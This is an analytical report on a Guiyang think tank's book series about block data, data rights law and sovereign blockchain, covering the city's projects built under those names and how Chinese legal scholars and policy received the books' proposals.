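# The Key Laboratory of Big Data Strategy's books on block data, data rights law and sovereign blockchain

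## The Guiyang laboratory, its Expo launches and the Block Data series

The Key Laboratory of Big Data Strategy (大数据战略重点实验室, "the Laboratory") is a Chinese think tank with research centres in Beijing and in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in the south-west. Since 2015 it has published three series of books on how a society should organise its data. *Block Data* deals with pooling the data of a district or a city. *Data Rights Law* covers who may own, use and share data, and *Sovereignty Blockchain* proposes putting blockchains, which are ledgers shared across many computers, under state law. Newsfile's press notice *World's First Multilingual Big Data Terminology (20 Volumes) Launched in Guiyang, China* (2021) calls the three series a "Digital Civilization Trilogy". The books developed alongside Guiyang's campaign to become China's "big data valley", and several of them launched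 at the China International Big Data Industry Expo, which the city has hosted since 2015.

### Founders, money and Lian Yuming

Guiyang's municipal government and the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission founded the Key Laboratory of Big Data Strategy in April 2015. The front matter of the Laboratory's *Data Rights Law 1.0* also names two organisations on which the Laboratory relies, the Global City Development Corporation Council in Beijing and the Guiyang Innovation-Driven Development Strategy Research Institute. Lian Yuming, an urban-development specialist with a doctorate in engineering, is president of both and director of the Laboratory. The book credits the Beijing Cosmopolis Cultural Exchange Foundation with funding its publication. It gives no budget, so it is unclear how much of the research the two founding governments pay for.

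Lian began working in Guiyang in March 2014, when he took a temporary post in its government as assistant to the mayor. That move led to his directorships in the city. He also sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national advisory body, which debates policy and submits proposals but does not pass laws.

Chen Gang, then Guiyang's Communist Party secretary, chaired the editorial board of the first three Block Data volumes and stayed on as an adviser for the next two. His preface to the Laboratory's *塊數據 1.0* (2020), the Hong Kong edition of the first volume, explains block data more plainly than anything else in the series. He dated it February 2015, two months before the Laboratory formally existed. Mei Hong, a computer scientist who wrote another preface, traced the book to the thinking and practice of the city's leaders.

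The Laboratory is a poor judge of Guiyang's success because the people who sponsored the policy also supplied its theory, though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong. The publicity also came from insiders, as the 2021 notice lists Lian's Guiyang institute as its press contact. Lian's CPPCC seat gives him a channel to national policymakers, but showing that any of them acted on what he sent would require separate evidence.

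### What came out when, and where

Lian recalls that the first volume appeared at a press conference for the 2015 Expo. The evidence that *Data Rights Law 1.0* was launched at an Expo is an announcement made three weeks ahead, PR Newswire's *"Data Rights Law" The World's First Theoretical Monograph Global Launch* (2019). *Sovereignty Blockchain 1.0* is a borderline case. It was launched jointly in Guiyang and Hangzhou on 30 June, according to China Daily's *Block chain theory published in Guiyang, Hangzhou* (2020). But the pandemic had pushed that year's Expo largely online and extended it to run from 26 May to 30 September, and Qian (2025) counts the book among the Expo's releases in a *Guiyang Daily* retrospective, *线上线下齐聚数博*.

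Other dates come from *Korean version of big data book released in Guizhou* (2019), a provincial government notice, and from the library record in *Sovereignty blockchain 2.0* (Lian, 2022). Lian's prefaces establish the years of the middle volumes of Block Data. He signed them on 1 April 2016, 3 April 2017 and 3 April 2018, which is consistent with launches at the Expo in late May but does not prove that they happened there.

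| Setting | Volume | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| Expo | *Block Data 1.0* | 2015, press conference for the first Expo |
| Expo | *Data Rights Law 1.0* | 28 May 2019, Guiyang (date as announced beforehand) |
| Expo period, two cities | *Sovereignty Blockchain 1.0* | 30 June 2020, Guiyang and Hangzhou |
| Elsewhere | *Block Data 2.0*, Korean edition | 28 January 2019, Guiyang, Beijing, South Korea, Japan and the United States |
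| Publication date only | *Block Data 2.0*, *3.0*, *4.0* | 2016, 2017, 2018 |
| Publication date only | *Block Data 5.0* | by 2019 |
| Publication date only | *Sovereignty Blockchain 2.0*, English edition | 2022, Springer, Singapore |

So the series continued after 2021, at least in English. The Laboratory was also at the Expo on 28 May 2021, with a twenty-volume multilingual dictionary of big data terms that isn't part of the three series. Its presence after that is harder to trace. Qian's newspaper previewed the Expo of 27–30 August 2025 and its 36 side events, including a Huawei business festival and a virtual Formula 1 race, but mentioned no book from the Laboratory. Such previews are selective, so this is only weak evidence that the Laboratory was absent. It is unclear whether the Laboratory had any part in the 2026 Expo.

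### Strips and blocks

Mei points out in his preface that the Laboratory took its vocabulary from the words Chinese officials use for how their state divides its work. A *tiao* (条, strip) is the vertical line from a ministry down to its local bureaus, and a *kuai* (块, block) is the territory that a local government runs across all those lines.

The Laboratory defines block data as the sum of all data on people, events and things that arise in one physical space or administrative area. Strip data (条数据) are data that a single industry or agency links together for its own purposes, such as a bank's accounts or the police's population register. Chen uses a department store as an example. Each product has a strip of data covering its manufacture, advertising, sales and repairs. None of these strips records that a popular film in the store's cinema lifted sales that evening, or how the weather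 and the car park affected trade. Combining all the data from the building would reveal these connections. The series is about block data at the scale of a neighbourhood or city.

The complaint about strips is concrete and mostly convincing. The police, family-planning and civil-affairs offices have conflicting population figures because each keeps its own. When local governments try to build shared databases, their own departments object that a higher ministry must consent first or that the data must stay secret. A forecaster who sees only the growth of industrial capacity will predict more growth and miss the environmental and labour data that point the other way.

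The remedy is thinner. The Laboratory likens the block to a computer's motherboard and the strips to cards that plug into it, and it names openness, sharing and connection as the mechanism by which blocks form. Yet these are exactly what the departments and companies refuse, on the Laboratory's own account. Whoever controls a strip is supposed to give up some autonomy and follow the rules of the block. Why would they? One chapter deals with a market for data, but a market helps only with owners who want to sell. (Jack Ma, then chairman of Alibaba, contributed a warm preface to a book that presents Alibaba as a company unwilling to open its data to others.)

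The Laboratory admits that the boundaries of a block are also hard to define, both in theory and in practice, and settles for boundaries that are elastic and change over time. Someone who lives in one district, works in a second and shops online leaves data in all three places, and an official can't use an elastic boundary to decide which platform should hold the record.

The concern with "people, events and things" grew out of district management in Beijing, though the abstract definition doesn't show this. Chen credits Dongcheng district, which in the early 2000s divided itself into a grid and sent inspectors round with handheld computers to check numbered public objects. When he worked in neighbouring Chaoyang, he extended the method to people and events. Block data is recognisably the same scheme, with networks and sensors doing much of the inspectors' work. The claims about a new stage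 of civilisation came later.

### Five volumes and a numbering trap

The later volumes add new subjects under the name "block data" more than they refine the original idea. The first volume, from 2015, defines block data and describes its uses in commerce, public services and government. In the Laboratory's *塊數據 2.0* (2020), first published in 2016, Lian proposes a "data sociology" that starts from the individual and uses data to analyse and predict what people do. The book also gives a first outline of activation dataology, the method described below, and a theory of "data gravitational waves" that supposedly pass between data whose value is related. The physics is a metaphor. A wave's strength depends on how closely the data are associated in value, but the passage introducing the idea gives no way to measure this.

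The 2017 volume, whose Hong Kong edition is the Laboratory's *塊數據 3.0* (2020), turns to sovereign blockchain and data rights, the subjects later developed in the two other series. In it, Lian also tries to distinguish block data, with its emphasis on fusion, platforms and people, from big data, with its emphasis on correlation, technology and the data themselves. These differences of emphasis are not enough to classify a given database as one or the other.

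The Laboratory's *塊數據 4.0* (2020), which dates from 2018, is devoted to activation dataology. The last volume, the Laboratory's *塊數據 5.0* (2020), is subtitled the theories and methods of data sociology and so returns to the series' 2016 theme. By December 2019 Lian was presenting data evolution, data capital and data game theory as the series' three new theories, though all three had already appeared in the closing chapter of the 2017 volume.

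The contents list of the English edition of the Key Laboratory of Big Data Strategy's *Block Data 2.0* matches the fourth Chinese volume chapter for chapter, from "Data Congestion in the Super Data Age" to "Cloud Brain Age". The second Chinese volume has ten quite different chapters. The provincial notice of 2019, however, describes the Korean "2.0" in terms that fit the second Chinese volume. A citation of "Block Data 2.0" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the language or subtitle. This report uses the Chinese volume numbers.

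### The five steps of activation dataology

The fourth volume starts from a problem Lian calls data congestion. More data meant more value when data were scarce, but he argues that adding data now reduces their value because useless records bury the useful ones. His proposed solution, activation dataology (激活数据学), is modeled on the human brain. The Laboratory divides it into five stages.

1. **Data search** prepares the material. The system actively looks for data about its target, describes the physical scene in as many dimensions as it can, and so collects the fuel for machine learning.
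2. **Association and fusion** is preprocessing. Software strips out noise, works out which records from different sources belong together and merges them.
3. **Self-activation** is the stage at which intelligence is supposed to arise. Individual agents learn from the merged data through deep neural networks, interact with one another and adjust their behaviour.
4. **Hotspot reduction** filters the output. The system discards data from the previous stage that are invalid or would distort the judgement, and frees computing power for the rest.
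5. **Swarm intelligence** brings people back in. Humans and machines work on the decision together, in the hope that the group will be more accurate and more stable than any member of it.

Most of this matches the usual steps in building a machine-learning system, which are collection, cleaning, training, selection and human review. The scheme adds an order and a vocabulary. The introduction defines each stage by its purpose but gives no rule for carrying it out. It offers no test for deciding that a record is useless, although the whole remedy for congestion depends on that decision. Lian calls activation dataology a theoretical hypothesis. He borrows freely from chaos theory, including the butterfly effect, but concedes that whether a "data butterfly" exists still needs investigation.

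The book's account of AI is also out of date. In 2018 the Laboratory could describe AI as confined to single specialised fields, but general-purpose models now work across many. The book's insistence that humans supervise AI in medicine and criminal justice has aged better.

### An invented example: three lists of risky buildings

A made-up example shows what a join can do. In a district of 10,000 buildings, three agencies keep lists that nobody has ever compared. The fire brigade lists 400 buildings with blocked exits or bad wiring, the housing bureau lists 300 with structural defects, and the civil affairs office lists 500 in which an old person lives alone.

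Joining the 1,200 entries by address shows that they cover 960 buildings: 750 appear on one list, 180 on two and 30 on all three. If the three problems occurred independently, the expected number on all three lists would be 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.6. Block data is useful here because no agency could have found the 30 buildings alone, and inspectors can now visit them first.

Real addresses are messy, so the software will make mistakes when it links records. Suppose it starts from the fire brigade's records and misses each true link to another list one time in ten. A building on all three lists needs two links, so the software finds it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves about 24 of the 30. Suppose also that when it has correctly linked a building on two lists, it attaches a neighbour's record from the third list one time in twenty. That adds about 8 false cases (180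 × 0.9 × 0.05). The inspectors receive 32 addresses, close to the correct total of 30, but a quarter of the entries are wrong and six of the most dangerous buildings are missing.

Hotspot reduction can also mislead inspectors if they treat the discarded buildings as noise. Suppose the system drops the 750 buildings that appear on only one list. If each of those has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fire in a given year, and each of the 30 flagged buildings has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the district should expect 0.75 fires a year among the discarded buildings and 0.3 among the flagged ones. The discarded group has more fires even though the system correctly ranked each flagged building as riskier.

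Joining the lists also reduces privacy. If twenty employees in each agency can open their own list, a full join lets sixty people open all three. Three times as many people can then look up where an old person lives alone, and read in the same row that the exit is blocked. Residents told the civil affairs office that they lived alone so that they could get care. One office could instead compute the join and send the inspectors only the addresses, without the reasons. This would keep most of the benefit, but it conflicts with the block data ideal of open sharing. The Laboratory saw the danger early. Its second volume, oddly for a book that recommends more pooling, says that humanity was entering an era without privacy in which the abuse of data could not be reversed. Part of the Laboratory's answer was legislation on data rights.

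### What Guiyang built

Much of what the city first presented as block data was infrastructure. Li (2015), in *China's big data valley welcomes new age of block data*, reported from the first Expo that Guiyang had started a free citywide Wi-Fi project and opened a data exchange, which expected 200 million yuan in trade by the end of the year. The Wi-Fi project fits the theory in the first volume, which treats broadband, wireless networks and connected sensors as the means of forming a block.

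A more distinctive project is the "data cage" (数据铁笼), which Lian cited in 2016 as the best example of governing by data. The city records each step officials take in using their powers, so that software can flag irregularities and warn of risks before anyone has to complain. The project applies block data to the government itself, which partly answers the suspicion that such systems only watch residents. The Laboratory's summary lists many aims, from finding risks to preventing them, but gives no count of abuses caught or false alarms.

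The Government Logical Data Model came closest to a working tool for joining strips. A logical data model is a common description of the things in databases, such as people, addresses and licences, and of the relations between them. It allows two departments' records to refer to the same building. *Block data to improve government* (Dai, 2017) describes the model's presentation at the Expo on 27 May 2017. Audaque, a data company from Shenzhen, was the main designer and drew on data from governments in twelve Chinese cities and provinces. The model could hold databases for identity checks, social security and administrative approvals, and Guiyang planned to use it in its government cloud platform.

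Neither Dai nor Li reports any measured results. Dai doesn't say how many records the model matched correctly or how much time it saved residents who needed permits. Such figures would have been fairly easy to collect, since a city can time its approvals before and after a system goes live. Without them, the projects show that Guiyang built systems under the block data name, but not that pooling data by area worked better than ordinary sharing between departments would have.

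The term also spread beyond Guiyang. *Research on Disaster Early Warning and Disaster Relief Integrated Service System* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), from the National Geomatics Center of China in Beijing, names block data theory as the basis of its design. The idea suits disaster relief well, because a flood affects everything in one place, whichever ministry is responsible for it. The other techniques the paper lists, data fusion and service aggregation, do not depend on the Laboratory's theory.

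## Sovereignty Blockchain and the claim of data sovereignty

The Laboratory's theory of data rights, its proposed new category of legal rights over data, covers states as well as people and companies. In the third chapter of *Data Rights Law 1.0*, the Laboratory defines data sovereignty as a country's highest jurisdiction over all data that people, companies and other organisations generate within its territory. On this account, a sovereign state controls its data, develops its own data industry and technology, and makes its own data laws.

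Developing an industry doesn't fit well with the other two powers, because a government can pass a data law within a year but can't create a chip industry by law. The Laboratory includes this requirement because it fears "data hegemony", in which countries that depend on foreign technology become data colonies. It cites China's reliance on American chips and the American surveillance programme PRISM. These are good reasons to want a domestic industry, but making one part of the definition would leave most countries less than sovereign, including many that write and enforce strict data laws.

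### Supreme at home, relative abroad

Later in the chapter, the Laboratory widens the definition to include ownership of a country's data and extends the claim to data that its nationals own across borders. Suppose a Chinese company keeps customer records on a server in Germany. China can claim the records because their owner is Chinese, and Germany can claim them because they are on its territory. Such disputes would be routine if every state adopted the definition.

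The Laboratory proposes "relative sovereignty" under a United Nations framework, with states giving up part of their sovereignty through treaties. It reasons that data crosses borders so easily that jurisdictions overlap, and that service providers can exploit the differences between national rules to escape their obligations. Small countries can't secure their data alone, while powerful ones can enforce their own claims and endanger everyone else's.

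This is partly compatible with supreme national jurisdiction. A state can be the highest authority within its borders and still bind itself by treaty, as states do over tax and extradition, and the Laboratory's account of legislative power allows for treaties. But in the same passage the Laboratory promises states complete control over domestic data, free from interference by any other state. A treaty that let German police obtain records from a server in Guiyang would limit that control. The Laboratory offers a principle but leaves future negotiators to settle which powers a state should give up and who decides when two states both refuse to yield.

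The Laboratory also cites reports by UN expert groups as evidence of an international consensus that sovereignty applies to cyberspace. That consensus is limited, and even *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), a paper by a group of Chinese universities and research institutes that strongly endorses the idea, acknowledges that countries differ over how to exercise sovereignty online.

Chinese law gave the Laboratory only indirect support, because the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 established cyberspace sovereignty without mentioning data sovereignty. The Laboratory argues that the two are consistent because data is the only "thing" in cyberspace. But networks also include cables, servers and users, and the Chinese text of the 2020 statement claims sovereignty over facilities and users as well as data. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Laboratory more plausibly calls data sovereignty one part of cyberspace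 sovereignty.

### How a blockchain keeps a shared record

Yang Hao (2021) explains in *链基治理* that a blockchain is essentially a shared database. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy. They group new entries into blocks, and each block contains a short code, or hash, computed from the block before it. Changing an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so anyone with an unaltered copy can detect the change. A consensus rule determines which block comes next. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle for the right to add it, while the members of a closed ledger can simply vote.

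A smart contract is a program on the ledger that carries out a transaction once certain conditions hold. It might release a payment when a buyer receives access to a dataset. But the program can use only information that is on the ledger or that someone supplies to it. It can't independently verify whether the dataset is accurate, or whether the buyer deleted it when the licence ran out.

### From a city white paper to a book series

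Guiyang introduced the term "sovereign blockchain" (主权区块链) in a white paper called *贵阳区块链发展和应用* ("Guiyang blockchain development and application"). *《贵阳主权区块链技术与应用》白皮书发布* (Huanqiu 2020) and China Daily date it to December 2016. China Daily describes its purpose as using blockchains to improve government, the economy and people's livelihoods. Chen Feng, the main drafter of a second white paper in 2020, told Liu Hui (2020, *区块链技术即将步入寻常百姓家*) that the concept was meant to solve the problem of mutual trust among many participants. Blockchains in general have that purpose, so the word "sovereign" must refer to the state's authority over the chain.

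Before Guiyang's paper appeared, the China Blockchain Technology and Industry Development Forum, an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had published *中国区块链技术和应用发展白皮书（2016）* on 18 October 2016, with help from companies such as Ant Financial. Chen claims priority only for the new term and for a government white paper issued in the name of a provincial capital. Among cryptocurrency developers, the term means almost the opposite. *Sovereign application*, a glossary entry from the blockchain project Celestia, defines an application as sovereign if it has its own chain and so doesn't have to follow the social consensus of a shared one.

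The Laboratory took up the term within about four months of the white paper, when Lian signed the preface to *Block Data 3.0*, subtitled *Order Internet and Sovereign Blockchain*. It is unclear whether Laboratory staff also helped write the white paper. At the Expo that May, "sovereign blockchain" was among ten new big data terms selected for recognition, and China Daily later called it an official scientific term. This is weak evidence of outside interest because Guiyang hosts the Expo and the Laboratory has a research base linked to the national committee for scientific terms.

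By the time of *Sovereignty Blockchain 1.0*, the subtitle had grown to *Orderly Internet and Community with a Shared Future for Humanity*. The English edition (Lian, 2021) bases the idea on theories of data sovereignty, social trust and smart contracts, which fit together reasonably well as parts of a transaction. Data sovereignty determines whose law governs who may sell a dataset, digital trust is supposed to make strangers willing to deal, and the smart contract carries out the deal. The book also covers changes in the law on data and digital rights. The Laboratory's announcement, *Sovereignty Blockchain calls for a global community for digital trust*, adds "Tech for Good" and the philosophy of mind of Wang Yangming, a Neo-Confucian thinker. These may give people a reason to use technology well, but they offer no technical guidance for building a ledger.

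The second volume, Lian's *Sovereignty blockchain 2.0*, is subtitled *New forces changing the world of future*. According to the library record, digital currency is a main subject and the book will give policymakers a quick grasp of the technology. When the first volume came out, Lian had already named digital identity, digital currency and digital order as forces of change, so the sequel seems to extend that theme.

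### Information, value, order

*Data Rights Law 1.0* sets out the account of the internet's development on which the series depends. The internet of information lets people communicate freely but also floods them with useless and distorted material. The internet of value uses blockchains to transfer money and other assets without a trusted intermediary. The internet of order then adds law and national sovereignty, so that rights over data are clear and enforceable. The Laboratory compares the internet to a highway, big data to the cars and blockchains to the traffic rules.

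The Laboratory cites a World Economic Forum white paper for the step from information to value. The Forum's announcement (2017) describes that shift but recommends that companies, governments and civil society govern the technology together. Don Tapscott, a co-author, wanted every organisation to contribute to the community's self-governance. The paper therefore supports the second stage but offers little support for a third stage built on state sovereignty.

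China Daily presented the progression as the "basic law" of the internet's development. It works better as a policy proposal, because the stages coexist and people can send value over a public blockchain without any move towards state control. The Laboratory gives no way to measure whether a country has reached the internet of order. *区块链数据主权技术与应用* (2020), a Chinese survey of blockchain technology, repeats the three steps but doesn't test the forecast.

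### Who would run the ledger

Neither the publisher's summary of the first volume nor the Laboratory's announcement mentions a rule for admitting members or correcting entries. *Data Rights Law 1.0* says that technical rules are not enough and calls for laws on competition, security and personal data, but it also gives no design. Guiyang's second white paper, released on 26 May 2020, is more specific. It proposes a consortium chain, a ledger that a group of approved organisations runs jointly.

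In Huanqiu's *专家解读《贵阳主权区块链技术与应用》白皮书* (2020), officials and engineers summarise the design as "graded governance, authorised admission". The network has four tiers: national management nodes, root nodes for provinces and cities, application nodes for regions, and access nodes.

| Question | Ordinary public blockchain | Guiyang's sovereign blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits participants? | Nobody; anyone can run the software | An authority, which must approve each member |
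| Who can correct or halt the record? | No single party; enough participants must adopt the change | No published rule; the upper tiers are the likely candidates |
| Whose law governs? | Local laws bind the participants, but no state runs the ledger | Chinese law, with supervision as part of the design |

The missing rule on corrections matters because the Laboratory also lists a right to modify data among its data rights, and people will struggle to exercise it if nobody can alter the ledger. One solution is to keep personal records in an ordinary database and put only their hashes on the chain. An official can then correct a record, and the chain shows that it changed. Europe has faced a related problem with its public-sector network. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Blockchain and the limits of a ledgered sovereignty* points out that EU data protection law assumes one legal subject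 for each data point, which fits badly with a distributed ledger. Guiyang's requirement that members be approved would at least make it easier to identify who is responsible.

Chen promises too much when he says blockchains will free people from worry about others stealing their data. A ledger can record who registered a dataset and who received permission to use it, but it can't stop someone with access from copying the data elsewhere. It will also preserve a false claim of ownership just as it would a true one.

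### Would an ordinary database do?

If the state chooses the blockchain's members and can overrule them, it could run a central database more cheaply. Michels and colleagues, in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, note that approved users of a closed system are likely to trust one another more, which reduces the need for distributed storage and consensus. The Laboratory writes in *Data Rights Law 1.0* that a centralised order doesn't require much trust but a distributed one does. By that reasoning, a state that already supplies order through law would have less use for a technology that produces trust.

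Approved members of a consortium chain can still distrust one another. Zhao Lei (2020), in *区块链类型化的法理解读与规制思路*, argues that consortium chains combine advantages of public and private ones, since several organisations vouch for the record and share information efficiently. For example, a shared log of who changed what could be useful to departments that guard their data strips, even though they belong to one government.

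How much protection members get depends on who runs the nodes. Suppose a city government and several banks share a mortgage ledger with seven nodes, and an entry counts once five nodes have signed it. If the city runs two nodes, it can neither add an entry alone nor block one that the other five support. With three, it can block any entry, because only four other nodes remain. With five, it can write whatever it likes. The banks could still use their old copies to prove that someone had rewritten a mortgage. But they would have to take that proof to a court of the same state, so the ledger would protect them from one another much better than from the government.

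I find the reply convincing for disputes between members, and not for disputes with the state.

The distinction also explains why governments want to control the consensus rule. Yang Hao argues that states should use ordinary political and legal power to do so, since whoever controls consensus controls the chain. Ji, in *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, traces China's interest in sovereign blockchain to the relative decline of national sovereignty in a globalised digital economy. On that reading the concept is defensive, whereas the Laboratory associates it with a new stage of civilisation. Lu, Wu and Liu (2021), in *Eroded sovereignty or algorithmic nation*, likewise conclude that the early expectation that blockchains would decentralise state authority described only part of what happened.

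Beijing runs a ledger of roughly the kind described in the reply, though it isn't called "sovereign". Its data directory blockchain went online in April 2019 to keep track of which department holds which data. According to Xinhua Silk Road, after more than three years it covered over 80 city departments, 16 districts and more than ten other institutions, with over half a million data directories and 2,700 information systems. This is evidence that a government can operate such a ledger at scale, but showing that it worked better than a well-run central catalogue would require comparing costs, errors and delays.

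The popularity of state-friendly blockchains in China does not prove their technical merit. Hai and Klingler-Vidra (2022), in *Chinese blockchain*, examined start-ups in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and found them converging on the central government's aims, with the state as their target customer. China had also banned cryptocurrencies, so companies had strong reasons to build closed ledgers.

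### ShareChain and its results

Guiyang and the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences jointly built ShareChain (享链), which Chen calls the city's first sovereign blockchain technology. The developers released its basic components and a cloud platform at the 2018 Expo. In 2019 they added a "ShareChain box", which connects users to the chain much as a router connects a home to the internet, and applications for preserving court evidence and tracking medical waste. In May 2020 provincial officials were planning pilots for electronic licences, credit records and the approval of construction projects.

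Liu reports that nearly 2,000 drivers of illegal taxis had by then moved to licensed work, but this involved a separate big data system for spotting unlicensed vehicles. Nothing in Liu's account connects that system to ShareChain.

The 2020 white paper also set out a two-phase demonstration project for 2021 to 2025, covering city government, finance, public services and industry. It is unclear whether Guiyang completed it. ShareChain was still in use in August 2024, when Guiyang Daily (2024) reported the launch of a digital collectibles platform based on it. The first releases were three items on revolutionary history, made with Xifeng county, and two on tourism. The newspaper gave no sales or user numbers, and there appears to be no published evaluation of whether ShareChain reduced disputes, sped up approvals or made agencies more willing to share data.

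## How Chinese legal scholarship and policy received the proposals

The Laboratory's main legal proposal, set out in *Data Rights Law 1.0*, is a new category of data rights (数权) that combines personality rights, such as privacy and reputation, with property rights. An owner can grant others a data usufruct, a limited right to use and profit from the data. The Laboratory sees the essence of data rights as the right to share, meaning the power to let others hold and use the same data.

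### Endorsements and a preface

The easiest praise to find is in the books' own publicity. Their covers carry endorsements, many from Chinese-language newspapers published overseas, and the press notice for the 2019 launch advertised a world first. Publishers choose cover endorsements, so the endorsements show who was willing to support the books publicly but give little indication of whether anyone had tested the argument.

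The preface to *Data Rights Law 1.0* by Huang Jin, president of the China University of Political Science and Law, deserves more weight. Because Huang is a lawyer, his support gave some professional standing to a project whose director trained as an engineer. But people write prefaces by invitation. It is unclear whether any legal scholar without ties to the project reviewed the book at length, so citations are a better test of its reception.

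### No mentions in 294 footnotes

Four articles from 2023 are a small sample of the debate among established law professors. Zhou Hanhua's *数据确权的误区* opposes new property rights in data. Wang Liming's *数据何以确权*, Liu Wenjie's *数据产权的法律表达* and Zhang Xinbao's *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* support them in different forms. The articles have 294 numbered footnotes between them, and none mentions Lian Yuming, the Laboratory or the title *Data Rights Law* (数权法). Liu teaches at Huang's university, so he was more likely than most to know the book.

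Four articles are weak evidence. If one in ten such articles cited the Laboratory, there would be about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of four picked at random did. If half cited it, the chance would be about 6%. So the books were probably not a standard reference in this debate, but they could still have had a modest following. The four articles also weren't a random sample, because they come from two leading journals, and scholars at that level often cite one another.

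The law professors also drew on work in their own field. Zhou cites a 2017 article by Long Weiqiu, who proposed giving users both personality and property interests in their personal information, and giving companies rights to operate data and hold it as an asset. The Laboratory took up data rights that same year, in the third volume of *Block Data*. The idea of combining personal and property interests was therefore already under discussion in law journals before *Data Rights Law 1.0* appeared.

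### The Data Twenty Measures and the retreat from ownership

The 2023 articles respond to the Data Twenty Measures (数据二十条), which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in December 2022. The measures divide data property into rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products.

A bus company that keeps records of its passengers' trips, for example, holds the data resource. If it lets a software firm clean the records and combine them with weather reports, the firm gains a right to process and use them. When the firm then sells shops a forecast of how busy each stop will be, it operates a data product. The two companies can do all this without settling who owns the records.

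The drafters deliberately gave ownership a minor role. Zhou quotes an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, who described the approach as playing down ownership and emphasising use. Wang Liming approves because lawyers developed ownership for physical things and it implies a power to exclude everyone else. The Laboratory also starts from the difference between data and physical things but keeps data ownership in its system.

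Wang Liming is less happy with the wording of the three rights. He thinks "process and use" combines two separate activities, because companies can now analyse some data without processing it first. The right to operate "data products" might exclude raw data, and none of the three rights clearly covers destroying a dataset or giving it away, as an owner could. He would replace the list with rights to hold, use, profit from and dispose of data. The wording matters in practice because a court would have to decide what a buyer had acquired. The Measures are policy rather than legislation, and Article 127 of the Civil Code provides only that data receives whatever protection other laws give it.

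### Does data need a property right?

Zhou, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, bases his argument on a distinction from American legal theory. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must first get the holder's consent and agree a price, while a liability rule lets them take it and pay compensation that someone else sets afterwards. Property rules suit houses and cars, which have clear boundaries and an obvious possessor. Zhou argues that big data has neither, because many parties generate and use it at once, and that these parties can't realistically negotiate over every use.

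He then argues that a new right backed only by compensation would add nothing, because Chinese law already protects data more strongly than such a liability rule would. Criminal law punishes data theft, privacy law requires consent for many uses, and courts stop companies from copying their rivals' data. In Zhejiang province, nine of the ten civil judgments on data interests between 2016 and mid-2021 found unfair competition.

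Zhou also objects that new rights would block the use of data. He draws on the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people can refuse permission that a resource goes to waste. If a project needs consent from 50 independent holders and each agrees 95% of the time, it gets all 50 consents only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The European Commission considered a "data producer's right" in 2017 but dropped it after wide opposition, including from industry.

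Wang Liming, of Renmin University, has a good reply on the gaps in existing law. Unfair competition law deals with disputes between competitors, and judges apply it to data through broad general clauses. It can establish that a company's rival behaved badly, but not what a bank would receive if a borrower pledged a dataset as security. Wang also reduces the number of people who can refuse by giving the property right to the company that collects and processes the data. Its users keep their privacy rights and certain powers to see, copy and correct what they supplied. If five processors must agree instead of 50 holders, the chance of success in the example rises to about 77%.

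The anticommons objection is more serious for the Laboratory. Like the Laboratory, Zhou wants more people to use the same data, but he thinks layering rights on a dataset works against this. The Laboratory gives the owner, holders of usufruct and the people described in the data different claims to one dataset. It therefore needs a rule for whose refusal counts, and calling sharing the essence of the right doesn't provide one.

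### Who should hold it

Scholars who accept a new right still disagree about what form it should take. Liu Wenjie argues for a single right held by the data producer, the party that invests in making the data and decides how to make it. A public review site would hold the right to its reviews because the platform arranges and controls them. In a private WeChat account, the user would hold the right, even though Tencent stores the data, because the user creates and deletes the content.

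He rejects a bundle of independent rights because each right may be useless alone. Someone who buys only the right to use a dataset can't use it if another person has bought the right to possess it. The journal's editors noted that all three articles in that issue's special section, including his, opposed a bundle.

Liu Wenjie ranks the power to grant access first among the producer's powers, since a customer can often use data without copying it. This is close to the Laboratory's right to share, but Liu gives the producer control over access and says that nobody should force a producer to open its data merely because others would find it useful. Competition law could still require a dominant company to grant access.

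Zhang, also at Renmin University, agrees with the Laboratory that data property belongs in a new category, which he places beside real rights (rights over things such as land or goods) and intellectual property. He disagrees about personal data. The Laboratory keeps personality and property interests together, whereas Zhang gives personality interests to the individual and property interests to the processor. One of his reasons is that a single person's record is worth very little. If a dataset about ten million people earns 50 million yuan, an equal split gives each person five yuan, before deducting the cost of calculating and distributing the shares. Zhang's division is easier to administer, but it leaves people with no share of a total that may be large.

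Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, has come closest to the Laboratory's proposals. In 2020 he proposed that whoever originates data should own it and that the processor should have a data usufruct. In *Data Property Rights* (2023), he derived the three rights in the Measures from that usufruct.

The resemblance between Shen's 2020 article and *Data Rights Law 1.0*, which came out earlier, is poor evidence that he borrowed from it. He names the market for land as his inspiration. In China the state or a rural collective owns land, and others hold rights to use it, so any Chinese lawyer looking for a way to separate ownership from use would probably think of land.

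Zhou disputes the comparison with rural land reform, where the lesser rights depend on the collective's ownership. He reads the three data rights as rights of use held by equals, with no owner above them. His reading fits the Measures better, since they name no owner, but Shen's explains who gets control back when a right to use data expires. Liu Wenjie solves that problem without an owner, because in his account the producer keeps the underlying right throughout.

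### Sharing in the work of 2025 and 2026

Later work gives more attention to people who help create data but don't control it. Wang Nian (2025), in *数据来源者权利及其实现*, discusses a farmer who buys a smart seed drill that records soil and water conditions as the farmer works the fields. The manufacturer may hold the records, but nobody could have made them without access to that land. Privacy law doesn't help the farmer much, because most of the data isn't about a person.

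Wang Nian would give such contributors a right of fair use against the company that holds the data. The farmer could see the records, have errors corrected and send a copy to another firm, but couldn't use them to build a competing seed drill. This defines sharing more precisely in law than the Laboratory does, because it specifies who can make a request and requires the company to comply. It also fills part of the gap in Zhang's scheme by giving contributors access to the data even if they aren't paid.

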